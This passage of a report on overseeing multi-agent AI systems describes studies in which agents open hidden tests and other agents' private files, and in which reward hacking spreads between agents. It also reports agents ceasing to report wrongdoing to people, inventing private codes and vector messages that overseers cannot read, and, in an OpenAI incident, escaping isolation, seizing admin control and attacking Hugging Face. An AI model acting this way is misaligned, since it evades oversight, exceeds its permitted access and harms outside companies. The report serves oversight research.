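The tree fits much better, although the comparison depends partly on counting work in the team's shared archive as coordination. In a real tree, agents would deal mainly with their superior, but these specialists spent between 1% and 3% of their time on contact with the chief, whatever the size of the team. In the larger teams, the time they spent on one another rose from 4.7% to about 12% during training. An overseer who knew only how much time the team spent coordinating could easily overestimate how well informed the chief was.

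Teams with room for two to four specialists scored best when they spent 5% to 15% of their time coordinating, and larger teams scored best at 15% to 20%. Teams that spent more than 40% scored below average. This doesn't prove that coordination lowered their scores, because harder tasks may require more coordination and also produce lower scores.

The agents' private reasoning also became more clipped as training went on, with fewer uses of "a", "an" and "the" per 100 words, though the decline wasn't steady. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the model learned to leave words out to save time under the deadline. They didn't measure this in the agents' messages.

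Destefanis and Aste found that agents also use messages sparingly. On the shared-specification task, teams of two sent an average of 6.1 messages per run, teams of four sent 28.5 and teams of eight sent 71.3. Much of the increase came from agents contacting each other for the first time. The average number of messages each agent sent each teammate fell from about three in teams of two to 1.3 in teams of eight. Most pairs that communicated at all first did so early in the run, and a smaller number of pairs sent most of the later messages.

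In a longer chain of 16 steps, the number of messages stopped growing with team size. Teams of eight and teams of 16 both sent about 47 messages, but the larger teams sent fewer to named colleagues (12, down from 35) and more to everyone at once (34, up from 12). A broadcast saves the sender effort, but each recipient still has to read it. If every agent reads every broadcast, a team of eight has about 120 messages to read in total and a team of 16 has more than 500. A person following the conversation would have about 47 to read in either case.

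These figures come from short, artificial tasks and vary a lot. Destefanis and Aste ran one set of conditions twice with identical instructions and got an average of 31.4 messages per run the first time and 2.0 the second. An overseer trying to spot trouble from unusual message traffic would find it hard to define normal traffic.

### Coordination through files and traces

A message to one agent informs only that agent, while any number of agents can read a shared file. To see how much this matters, Destefanis and Aste told some teams not to coordinate through shared files, let others choose, and told the rest to put everything that agents needed from each other into files.

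On the shared-specification task, eight-agent teams wrote about 42% less when they were required to use files than when they could choose, which cut the cost per run from roughly $4.30 to $2.50 at list prices. On the chained task, the same requirement made teams write about 10% more. Those teams were already passing their work along in files, so the rule mostly gave them more to write. With 16 agents on the longest chain, the rule raised tokens per run from 333,000 to 578,000, and every team passed the tests with or without it. The cheapest channel therefore depends on the work, and a company can't assume that its agents will use messages just because it has provided them.

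About a quarter of the teams that had to use files sent no messages. An overseer who read only messages would have seen none of their coordination, although the files were available. Files can be easier to follow than a conversation, since each one may set out the current state of the work in one place. But a file alone doesn't show who has read it.

Agents in the teams that Zarov and colleagues trained relied heavily on reading each other's traces. When the number of specialists doubled, the number of pairs exchanging private messages also doubled, but the number of trace reads rose by a factor of about 3.7. An agent doesn't have to write a message for another agent to read its trace. To find out why a specialist changed its approach, an overseer might need to know whose trace the specialist had just opened.

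Destefanis and Aste logged what agents read as well as what they wrote, and found that agents opened files not meant for them, which the researchers hadn't been looking for. Each program had to pass hidden tests. The instructions didn't mention these tests or tell agents to avoid them, and agents could access the files. Agents opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and another agent's private instructions in 129. In 18 runs, an agent opened files from a different run, so information could pass between teams that had no way to message each other. When the researchers repeated part of the study with decoy files, agents opened the decoy tests in 80% of 244 runs.

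The log covered only the agents' ordinary file tools, so it didn't record when an agent opened a file by typing a command. In ten runs, it didn't show anyone creating the finished program.

Agents can also coordinate by watching each other's prices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list, so the collusion continued but left no written evidence.

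### Does a hierarchy form?

Zarov and colleagues found that early in training, every specialist in a typical team reported directly to the chief. Later, chiefs began to hire lead engineers. In 15 environments where teams built software, leads rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. On research and engineering tasks not included in the training, they rose from about 2% to 8%.

In software teams with at least three specialists, agents read the lead's trace 15 times as often as another colleague's and messaged the lead 3.3 times as often. The chief read the lead's trace 25 times as often as any other specialist's, and looked at those other specialists 89% less than a chief did in a team without a lead.

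Bolton and Dewatripont's model predicts a hub like this, but the leads were not much like Radner's managers, who combine other people's results. The leads made twice as many tool calls on the product itself as their colleagues, and 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Zarov and colleagues compare this to a surgical team, an old idea in software engineering in which one programmer writes the core of a program and everyone else supports that person.

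Leads did send reports. In one task, the lead of a team writing a chess program told the chief that 1,150 of 1,270 tests were passing. It sorted most of the remaining failures into groups and named the teammate working on each. A person could have read and understood the report in a minute, but it was addressed to another agent.

On average, leads received about five times as much text from their teammates as they sent to the chief. If the chief condensed that text by the same factor before answering a person, the person would get about one word for every 25 that the specialists had sent to the leads.

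Giving an agent a title didn't have the same effect. In some teams, Destefanis and Aste told one agent that it was the coordinator. Messages didn't concentrate on that agent, and when the researchers repeated the hardest version of the task, teams with and without a coordinator succeeded about equally often. Anthropic ran a similar test in which up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. One version of the instructions made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it, but this made little difference to the results. A company that appoints a coordinator so that a person has only one agent to watch may find that most of the work never passes through it.

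The task seems to affect how agents organise more than the titles they are given. When eight agents had to piece together one specification, each stayed in regular contact with an average of 5.5 of the other seven. When they worked on a chain, the average was three. A similar contrast appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, as summarised by Zarov and colleagues. Anthropic gave a hundred agents only messaging tools. On tasks that involved writing mathematics in a form a computer can check, about a dozen agents became intermediate leaders between the overall lead and the rest. On a task involving a knowledge base, the same model's team stayed flat. In tests with teams of one to a hundred agents, scores rose with team size, but each additional agent helped less.

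A hierarchy can also help when somebody designs it for the job. Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026), in *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, simulated 25 wildfire missions with up to 50 drones, helicopters, bulldozers and firefighters. One kind of manager divided up work that could happen at the same time, and another took the team through stages, such as finding the fire before flying crews to it. Hierarchies designed by people scored 64% higher on average than four earlier methods, and those designed by language models scored 44% higher. The study compared whole systems, so the hierarchy may not account for all of the difference.

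Hierarchy can therefore return even when a message costs a fraction of a cent, because agents still need time to read each one. But all the managers in these teams were AI. They helped the team work, but information reached a person through them only if the chief passed it on.

### How well do agents check each other?

Few reports reach a person, but that would matter less if machine managers and reviewers caught most mistakes. Among the teams that Zarov and colleagues trained, the share in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose over time from 40% to 67%. Reviewers, verifiers and similar roles grew from 13% to 26% of hires.

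Some of these reviews caught serious errors. On a task to design an optical component, one agent reported a score of 0.168. The verifier recalculated it from the original data, got 0.0015 and found that the design met none of the optical requirements. The first agent then found a bug in its own program. In a simulated betting business, an analyst tested a colleague's prediction model on fresh data and found that it lost money, and the chief stopped the betting.

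But the author and the reviewer were copies of the same model. They had different instructions and had read different things, so they had some chance of noticing different mistakes. The researchers didn't measure how often both made the same mistake, so nobody knows how close these reviews come to an independent second opinion.

Agents can also discuss a problem at length without solving it. Destefanis and Aste gave teams an eight-step program for calculating invoices. Teams of two and of four succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step each, failed at the same place every time. The agent that calculated tax was told to pass the figure on unrounded, and the next agent was told to round everything once at the end. In smaller teams, one agent had both instructions and could see how they fitted together. Agents in the teams of eight raised the issue of rounding in every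 run but never settled it.

The finished programs ran without obvious faults, and each agent judged its own step correct. A monitor that checked whether the agents had discussed rounding would have found that they had. It would have needed to compare the two sets of instructions or test the result to notice that the agents had not agreed.

Groups can also fail to bring out what one member knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts given to all four agents favored the worse option, while facts given to only one agent showed that the other was better. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A person who read only the discussion might make the same mistake,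 but the full traces would contain the missing facts because they include what each agent had been told.

### What does direct contact change?

Problems in a large network may come from the number of agents or from the contact between them. To separate the two effects on performance, Zarov and colleagues ran eight agents separately on the same task, had the model pick the best answer, and compared the result with that of a team that could bring in eight specialists.

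Across 14 sets of tasks, the team scored less than one percentage point higher on average. The separate agents took about 1.8 times as long because the model had to wait for the slowest of them and then read all eight attempts. The team did best on work that agents could divide up, such as research reports. The separate agents did better at finding obscure facts, where only one of them has to succeed. On tasks like the ones tested, a company that banned contact between its agents would lose a lot of speed but not much quality. The experiment didn't test which arrangement a person could oversee more easily.

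The evidence is better on how contact with other agents affects an agent's conduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. It studies reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Among agents that rarely cheated on their own, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Newsroom America reports that 4% of agents that had seen only legitimate work cheated.

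Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, and the agents carried the habit of cheating over to new tasks. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This is some of the strongest evidence that contact between agents matters separately from the number of agents. If 256 isolated agents each had a 2% chance of cheating, about five would cheat. If half of them had a cheating neighbour, the same rates would give about 59. Contact also makes cheating easier to trace, because an overseer who finds one cheat and has a record of which agents saw it can check those agents next.

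### Do agents report to people?

Zarov and colleagues tested whether agents would go to a person when something was wrong. They put their model in three invented situations at ten points during training, from step 50 to step 200.

In the takeover scenario, eight agents could end a human committee's control over them. They could also report concerns to an independent inspector. In the whistleblowing scenario, agents working as engineers were asked to sign a falsified safety report for a product with a known fire risk, and could contact a regulator. The cyberattack scenario was based on the OpenAI incident of July 2026. The researchers planted other agents that urged the team to join an attack to get credit for a task that nobody could solve. The team could alert the people running the evaluation.

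| Scenario | Harmful acts | Reports to people at step 50 | Reports later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | None by any of 2,400 agents | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined the attack | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150, 0% from step 186 |
| Whistleblowing | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36–38% around step 170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |

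The agents kept refusing to do harm, but in two of the three scenarios they almost stopped telling anyone outside the team. An overseer who relied on them to raise the alarm would have heard about nearly every takeover scenario at the start of training and almost none by the end.

In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation staff in 97% or more of runs up to training step 180, but this had fallen to 70% by step 200. Agents also wrote their objections on the shared message board. At step 170, for example, one listed the parts of the plan that would break the rules and told its teammates it would not take part. A monitor could therefore find these objections in the log even when no agent reported them to a person.

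Each scenario was run only 30 times at each point. If agents still reported in one run out of ten, 30 runs would include no reports about 4% of the time, so a result of zero doesn't prove that reporting had stopped altogether. In the cyberattack tests, the planted agents ran on the step-150 model up to step 180, but for the last three points they ran on the version being tested. This change can't explain the main decline, which had already happened by step 150.

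Zarov and colleagues suggest that the cause was a lack of rewards for such reports during training, which is plausible. The score was based on the team's task, minus penalties for tool-use errors and for hiring too few specialists. But reporting in the whistleblowing scenario recovered between steps 170 and 190, when training still didn't reward it, so something else must also have been involved.

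It is also unclear whether teamwork contributed to the decline. The researchers didn't train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, and they cite earlier work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex or they had other options. The effort of sending messages can't explain the decline either, because a report to a person was no harder to write at step 200 than at step 50. Training one version of the model to work alone, and another with a reward for justified reports, would help separate these explanations, and the researchers plan to try the second.

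A simpler experiment with the same model suggests that enforcement could help. Agents played a game in which each could contribute to a shared fund or keep its money. Without penalties, they contributed an average of 81% of their money at step 100 but only 31% at step 150, and contributions then recovered only to about 50%. When agents could punish those who gave too little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. A company might likewise get more reports if it required its agents to file them and checked that they did, though giving money in a game is very different from reporting a colleague.

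All three scenarios involved serious wrongdoing, so they don't show whether agents would also stop sending people ordinary progress reports. In other circumstances, agents do ask people for help. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. They began by sabotaging one another's work, in some cases by locking the others out of the system. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Across the models tested, many of the truces included a written explanation of the conflict and a request for a person to step in. Those agents couldn't finish their work until somebody decided which language to use, whereas the agents in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios could refuse and carry on without help from the people they might have told.

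## Do messages between agents stay readable to people?

An overseer who has every message still has to understand them. In the laptop example, one agent closed the exchange with "B ok, cap per v3", and only the agents had used v3. Agents start out writing ordinary language because their models learned from human text, but they can gradually move away from it by adopting shorthand, cutting messages down to fixed records, or replacing words with numbers passed directly from inside one model to another.

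### Why groups develop private codes

A *private code* is shorthand that saves effort inside a group and that outsiders must learn before they can read it. In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), Arrow treated learning such a code as an investment that people can't recover if they stop using it. Organisations therefore tend to keep the codes they started with, and two firms that do the same work can end up describing it differently. An agent can pick up a code by reading a few pages and may lose it when its session ends, so its investment is much smaller. Codes among agents might therefore change faster than a person could learn them.

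Jacques Crémer, Luis Garicano and Andrea Prat modelled the trade-off between specialised and shared codes in *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (2007). People in their model can learn only a limited number of words, so some words cover several events. A listener must then spend effort finding out which event is meant. The best code has precise words for common events and vague ones for rare events, so two departments that face different events would each like their own code. A shared code lets them work together but fits each department's work less well.

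A short calculation shows how much a tailored code can shorten messages. One group of purchasing agents reports four kinds of event in strings of bits (0s and 1s).

| Event | Share of messages | Tailored code | Uniform code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery on time | 1/2 | 0 | 00 |
| Delivery late | 1/4 | 10 | 01 |
| Wrong model sent | 1/8 | 110 | 10 |
| Supplier out of stock | 1/8 | 111 | 11 |

The uniform code always takes two bits. The tailored one averages ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, which is 12.5% less. A second group has unreliable suppliers, so its shares run in the opposite order. Its own tailored code would also average 1.75 bits, but the first group's code would average 2.625 bits for its messages. If both groups send equally many messages, the best code they can share is the uniform one.

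An overseer of fifty such groups may have to learn fifty codes. The same string can also mean different things in different groups. For example, 0 means "on time" in the first group and "out of stock" in the second, so an overseer who knew only the first code would read "out of stock" as "on time."

A group of agents that adopts shorthand lowers its own costs from the first shortened message, but the overseer bears the cost of learning it. If shorthand saves 20 tokens per message, it saves a tenth of a cent at the rate Willison's figures imply. An overseer who needs 100 minutes to learn one group's terms, at $60 an hour, spends $100, so the group would have to send 100,000 messages to save that much. Learning all fifty codes would take 83 hours.

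In Crémer, Garicano and Prat's model, unusual events get the vaguest words. These are the events an overseer cares about most, such as a payment to an unknown supplier, so a code that is efficient for the agents' daily work can still be poor for finding out what went wrong.

### Shorthand and slang

Emergence, a New York company, runs simulated worlds in which agents live together for weeks. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) introduced the platform in *Emergence World* because most tests of agents last only minutes or hours. In September 2026, the company released results from a second round, which Fernández de Lis (2026) describes in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*. Emergence set up eight worlds with the same rules and ten agents in each. Seven worlds each used one model, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, and the eighth used a mixture.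 The agents had 16 days, more than 120 tools, dozens of places to visit and access to real news, and nobody told them to invent words.

They invented many, and researchers could work out what some meant. The counts and meanings below come from Fernández de Lis, except that the last row's world and meaning come from Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026).

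| Term | World | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clean null" | GPT | A check found nothing, and that is itself evidence | 863 |
| "name-first" | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| "cold read" | Mixed | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| "the ledger remembers" | Mistral | Others will judge you by your past conduct | About 5,000 |

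Other messages made no sense to the researchers. One DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage here meant a tax on idle wealth, but the rest is unclear. Within days, the share of messages that the researchers couldn't understand rose to about 55% in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and more than 40% in the Claude world. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek world and was almost always below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. The Grok world collapsed on the fourth day.

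The Mistral agents repeated their most common phrase thousands of times, yet nearly all their messages stayed readable, so counting new terms is a poor way to measure how much an overseer can follow. It matters more whether a reader can work out the meaning from context, which depends partly on how much of the earlier conversation they have seen.

Saving effort explains only some of this language. "Name-first" is much shorter than its definition, as Crémer, Garicano and Prat's model would predict for an idea that comes up often. But the sentence about the valve is no shorter than a plain version would be. The agents may have been copying a style that had become common in their world. If so, reducing the effort each message takes wouldn't bring back plain language.

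Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that the study hasn't shown that agents invented an entirely new language or hid their conversations on purpose, despite headlines such as Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026). Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. Emergence ran each world only once, so the gap between Gemini and Qwen could be due as much to how those two conversations happened to develop as to the models.

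A much larger data set suggests that most invented terms don't catch on. Henry Price and Baronchelli (2026), in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, followed new names through about 2.6 million messages from nearly 45,000 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined names in all three settings, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name if they had been exposed to it, and adoption was highest close to whoever coined it. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names did better.

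The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which an overseer would want to know about. After agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, they coined many new names in a short time. An overseer might be able to use a sudden increase in new terms as a sign that agents have started something new, even before anyone knows what the terms mean.

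In follow-up experiments, separate populations settled on different conventions, as people also do. Baronchelli and Damon Centola paired people to name the same face and paid them when their answers matched. One name took over when anyone could meet anyone, but local names could persist when people met only some of the others. A company that divides its agents into isolated groups, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes, may limit the spread of cheating but have more codes to learn.

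Tighter limits on communication can push agents further from English. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes a test on a platform called GlossoGen, in which the patient is a sick alien that gives off sounds and colours. One agent can see the patient, another has the medical knowledge, and the patient gets worse if they take too long to communicate. The accompanying paper, *GlossoGen* (2026), reports that new, non-English languages emerged when capable models could communicate only a limited amount and could review each case afterwards. The languages had rules for building new expressions, so a glossary of known terms wouldn't have been enough to read them.

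However, new agents could learn these languages, including some models too weak to have created one. A machine reader might also learn them and translate for people, which would help with oversight. But this wouldn't help a person who has to take over from an agent halfway through a job. Schmidt Sciences notes that this handover is impossible if the person can't interpret the agent's earlier exchanges.

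In the examples so far, agents drifted from plain language out of habit or under pressure to be brief, not to mislead an overseer. The same may be true of the clipped reasoning of Zarov and colleagues' agents. Baronchelli notes that the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident gave special force to words such as "HOLD" and "VETO", but anyone could read those words.

### Compressed records

Developers also shorten messages deliberately, mainly because agents reread them. If ten agents take turns and each adds 1,000 tokens to a shared history, the later agents read a total of 45,000 tokens of earlier messages (1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 9)). Cutting each message to 200 tokens reduces that total to 9,000.

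In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested which parts of a message other agents need. In one setting, two agents each held half of the paragraphs relevant to a question and had to combine what they knew. In the other, one agent planned, a second criticised the plan, a third revised it and a fourth solved the problem. The researchers compared five ways of passing on an agent's work, including sending its complete output, a brief summary or only the conclusion.

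No method was best in both settings. Sending the complete output used many tokens and rarely gave the best results. Sending only the conclusion worked fairly well in the sequence, where each agent knew what the previous one had been asked to do. It worked badly when two agents each had half the evidence, because each needed to know what the other had read. In that setting, sending only the finished piece of work often gave accurate answers, but it used about three times as many tokens because, without any surrounding explanation, the agents missed the cues that they were done and kept talking.

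Huang and colleagues' own method, PACT, converts each agent's output into a record with three fields before other agents see it.

| Field | What it contains | In the laptop example |
|---|---|---|
| ACTION | What the agent did, or what the next agent should do | Order from supplier B |
| STATE | The evidence behind it | 12 laptops left; A delivers in 21 days, B in 5 |
| RESULT | The output that others need | 200 laptops for $180,000 |

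An agent can still reason at length, but its reasoning, repetition and discarded ideas stay out of the shared history. On average, PACT used 38.7% fewer tokens than the comparison methods, and teams using it did as well or better. With a 32-billion-parameter model, free-form conversation scored 50.1 out of 100 on one set of questions and used 8,857 tokens per question, while PACT scored 61.5 and used 4,821. In SWE-agent, a tool for fixing software, PACT cut the tokens per solved problem by 47%.

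The record about laptops is easier to read than "B ok, cap per v3". A finance director could learn the format once and use it for all fifty groups, but would have to learn each private code separately. A fixed format can also make messages more reliable. *MASBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work together with incomplete information, includes a format in which software fills in a line with the sender's position, load, goal and intended action. A second line reports an observation, and the model adds one short sentence in its own words. The software rejects invented quantities and unsupported coordinates, but it can't check whether the plan is sensible.

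The format leaves out some of what an overseer would want. The agent may have doubted supplier B's delivery promise, or considered buying 100 laptops from each supplier, but neither thought appears in the three fields. The director can recover these thoughts if the company also keeps each agent's full trace, which PACT allows because it controls only what enters the shared history. But the other agents would no longer see the doubts, so they would have less chance to act on them. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy and tokens, not whether people spot errors more easily in these records than in ordinary prose.

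Some ways of shortening agents' messages shouldn't make them harder for people to read. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to reduce agents' token use, attributes part of the waste in their messages to the padding in natural prose, which people don't need either. It also describes Optima, a method that trains agents to do the task, use few tokens and keep messages readable. A developer who rewards only task success and low token use has no reason to expect the messages to stay readable.

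### Passing numbers instead of words

In *latent communication*, one model passes its internal vectors to another instead of sending text. A vector is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A language model turns each token it reads into a vector and passes it through a series of layers, each of which produces a new vector called a hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to calculate the probability of every possible next token, then picks one. When agents exchange text, the sender passes on only the tokens it picked, without the hidden states or probabilities, and the receiver turns those tokens back into vectors.

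*Beyond Tokens*, Yingzhuo Liu's (2026) survey of eighteen research projects, explains the appeal of having agents send each other internal states instead of text. One token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state has room for more than 40,000 and can reflect which alternatives the model considered and how uncertain it was. Some methods send hidden states. Others send the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results from every layer, which lets the receiver continue as though it had read everything the sender read.

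The method called Interlat, which Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, works as follows:

1. One agent writes a plan for a task. Software saves its last hidden state just before each token, so a plan of 100 tokens produces 100 vectors.
2. A small trained network, the adapter, rescales the vectors so that the second agent's model can use them.
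3. The second agent's input begins with the task in ordinary tokens. The vectors follow, between one marker that opens the message and another that closes it.
4. The second agent processes the vectors as if they were words, and then acts.

The receiver has to learn to do this. Du and colleagues trained it to choose the right actions and to respond differently when they swapped in vectors from another task. They also penalised it for straying too far from what it would have done with the written plan. They sometimes replaced vectors early in a message with the plan's words, which made training more stable.

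They tested the method on mathematics problems and on simulated household tasks, which the agent had to complete within 20 steps. The household figures below are for a receiver with 7 billion parameters.

| Share solved | Vectors | Same system, plan sent as text | No message | Model trained on written plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks like those in training | 70.5% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 67.1% |
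| New household tasks | 65.4% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 64.9% |
| Mathematics | 36.9% | 34.4% | 33.3% | 38.4% |

Vectors did better than text in the same system, but part of that advantage comes from training the receiver to use vectors. A model trained fully on written plans came within half a point of the vector system on the new household tasks and did better overall in mathematics. The method also worked across model families, when a Qwen model sent vectors to a Llama model that had learned to use them.

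In a second stage, Du and colleagues trained another model to produce much shorter messages by feeding its hidden states back into itself without choosing words. Messages could be as short as eight vectors, which made communication up to 24 times faster while performance stayed competitive.

In the first stage, the sender writes a plan in words, which the company can save, although the vectors may carry information that the words don't. In the second stage, no written plan exists, so an overseer who wanted one would have to get it from a separate process and then check whether it matched what the receiver had used.

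### Does the receiver use the message?

A vector with room for 40,000 bits may carry less useful information than that. Zhang and Emu (2026) point out in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* that an agent might do better after receiving a message simply because the exchange gives it more computation. To test for this, they replaced the message just before it reached the receiver and kept everything else the same.

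The receiver tried each problem with no message, with the sender's message about that problem, and with the sender's message about a different problem of the same type. If the wrong message helps as much as the right one, the improvement can't come from information about the specific problem. The table splits the overall change in accuracy into the part that remains with the wrong message and the part that depends on having the right one.

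| Test | Model size | Overall change | Remains with the wrong message | Needs the right message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 4 billion parameters | −1.0 points | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 8 billion | +1.7 points | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Harder mathematics | 4 billion | +15.0 points | +8.3 | +6.7 |

On the harder problems, the smaller model kept more than half of its gain when the message was about something else, and the larger model kept most of its gain. In the first row, the overall change is close to zero because two larger effects nearly cancel. Receiving any message hurt performance, and the right content made up for most of the loss. The second row is less certain because it covers only 60 problems, so a change of 1.7 points amounts to one problem.

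Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write itself a message with the same amount of computation. The receiver can sometimes produce the useful content alone, so useful content in a message doesn't prove that having a second agent helped.

Their main results concern a method that passes on the key-value cache, and other methods may behave differently. Du and colleagues had tried a similar swap with Interlat. When they replaced the vectors with those from another task, success on the familiar household tasks fell from 70.5% to 61.4%, slightly below the result with no message. That receiver did depend on the content, as expected, because it was trained to tell matched messages from mismatched ones.

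The audit suggests that latent messages are less powerful than their capacity figures imply, but this is only partly reassuring for oversight. On the harder problems, the smaller model still gained 6.7 points from content that no person could read. Even an overseer who decoded a latent message might not know whether its information influenced what the receiver did. The same replacement test could help determine that, and it would also work on text messages, which agents may likewise receive without using.

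### Will developers keep messages in language?

The evidence for latent communication comes from research systems built on fairly small open models. The manuals for Claude Code and Google's Swarm describe channels that carry text, but they don't commit the companies to keeping it that way. Users who see only a finished answer couldn't tell whether the agents had exchanged text or vectors.

Some systems share key-value caches just to save time. If two agents need to process the same document, the second can reuse the first one's stored results. Liu's survey separates this from latent messages that agents exchange to collaborate. The document still exists as text, so an overseer loses no information, and a report that a company shares caches between agents doesn't prove that they communicate without words.

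Developers' public statements have dealt mainly with a single model's reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations warned that models which reason in vectors might leave little for a monitor to read. They recommended that developers measure how well monitors can follow a model's written reasoning and consider the results when deciding on training and deployment. The recommendation came from individual researchers, and a laboratory could follow it fully while still letting its agents send each other vectors. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared safety standards and wrote that no laboratory had solved monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Tech Times UK. Such standards could cover messages between agents if their drafters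 included them.

The commercial pressure to abandon text depends on how much of the work consists of messages. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, agents wrote 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. If each message were 500 tokens long, messages would make up about 1% of what the agents wrote, and even reducing them to zero tokens would save little. In a short chain where each agent mostly reads the previous one's plan, messages might take up half the time. Making them 24 times faster would then cut the total time by 48%.

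Exchanging vectors is also technically difficult, because a developer needs access to the inside of both models and usually has to train one to understand the other. Agents from different companies will therefore probably keep using text with each other. Liu concludes that vectors suit closely linked agents when speed matters and the user doesn't need to see the message, while text is better across organisations and wherever people have to oversee the work.

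Liu also reports that researchers have converged on using text for final answers and justifications and vectors for the steps in between. In the laptop example, the finance director would receive a clear explanation of why the company should pay $180,000 to supplier B. The log would also contain the six messages behind it, but each would be several thousand numbers, so the director could not check the explanation against them.

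## If every message is logged, who can read them all?

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 should have been a favourable case for oversight by log, because the agents wrote to each other in words and investigators later recovered nearly all of their messages. Yet staff saw signs of the messages and didn't stop them, and weeks later the agents attacked another company. The investigators needed AI to get through the record.

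### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks turned out to be impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these found that it could leave notes in a shared internal store of software packages, and it asked the other agents for help.

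In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reconstructed what followed. Three hours after the first note, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents divided up the work. One with a large computing budget took over the notes of an earlier agent and became a coordinator, though no person had appointed it. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Its recruiters persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to run experiments that could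 make them fail their own tasks.

The agents made rules for shared work, such as HOLD and VETO. When one asked whether to email a real researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the idea, saying it would manipulate a person, and the first agent dropped it. The rules didn't always work this well. An agent with a riskier plan gave the others about 40 seconds to object, then went ahead when none did.

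On 11 July about 700 agents, most of those active, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to find out how OpenAI's software would score them. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part. Many had noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task. One wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

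The agents spent much of this effort trying to fool a check that OpenAI didn't run. They had worked out the right answers within hours and could have submitted them and passed, but they believed that a grader would read their traces and fail them for cheating. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages without correcting this mistake, because the peers they asked had the same belief.

### What people noticed

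OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that agents had been leaving each other notes since May.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One posted the first request for a missing file | – |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | Some probed OpenAI's research network | After a security alert, staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised board; on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
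| 4–6 July | Heavy use put the package store out of action | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Agents started a new board | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | About 700 attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in |
| 19–20 July | Some broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and staff found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

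People at OpenAI therefore knew of the board about eight weeks before they connected the agents to Hugging Face, and had investigated agents' use of it two weeks before the attack. The record reached them in time, but they didn't recognise how serious it was. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board's existence and significance in early July. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

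AI monitors didn't make up for the limits of human review. OpenAI already used them to read agents' reasoning, but mainly when staff used agents for coding and less in research tests like this one.

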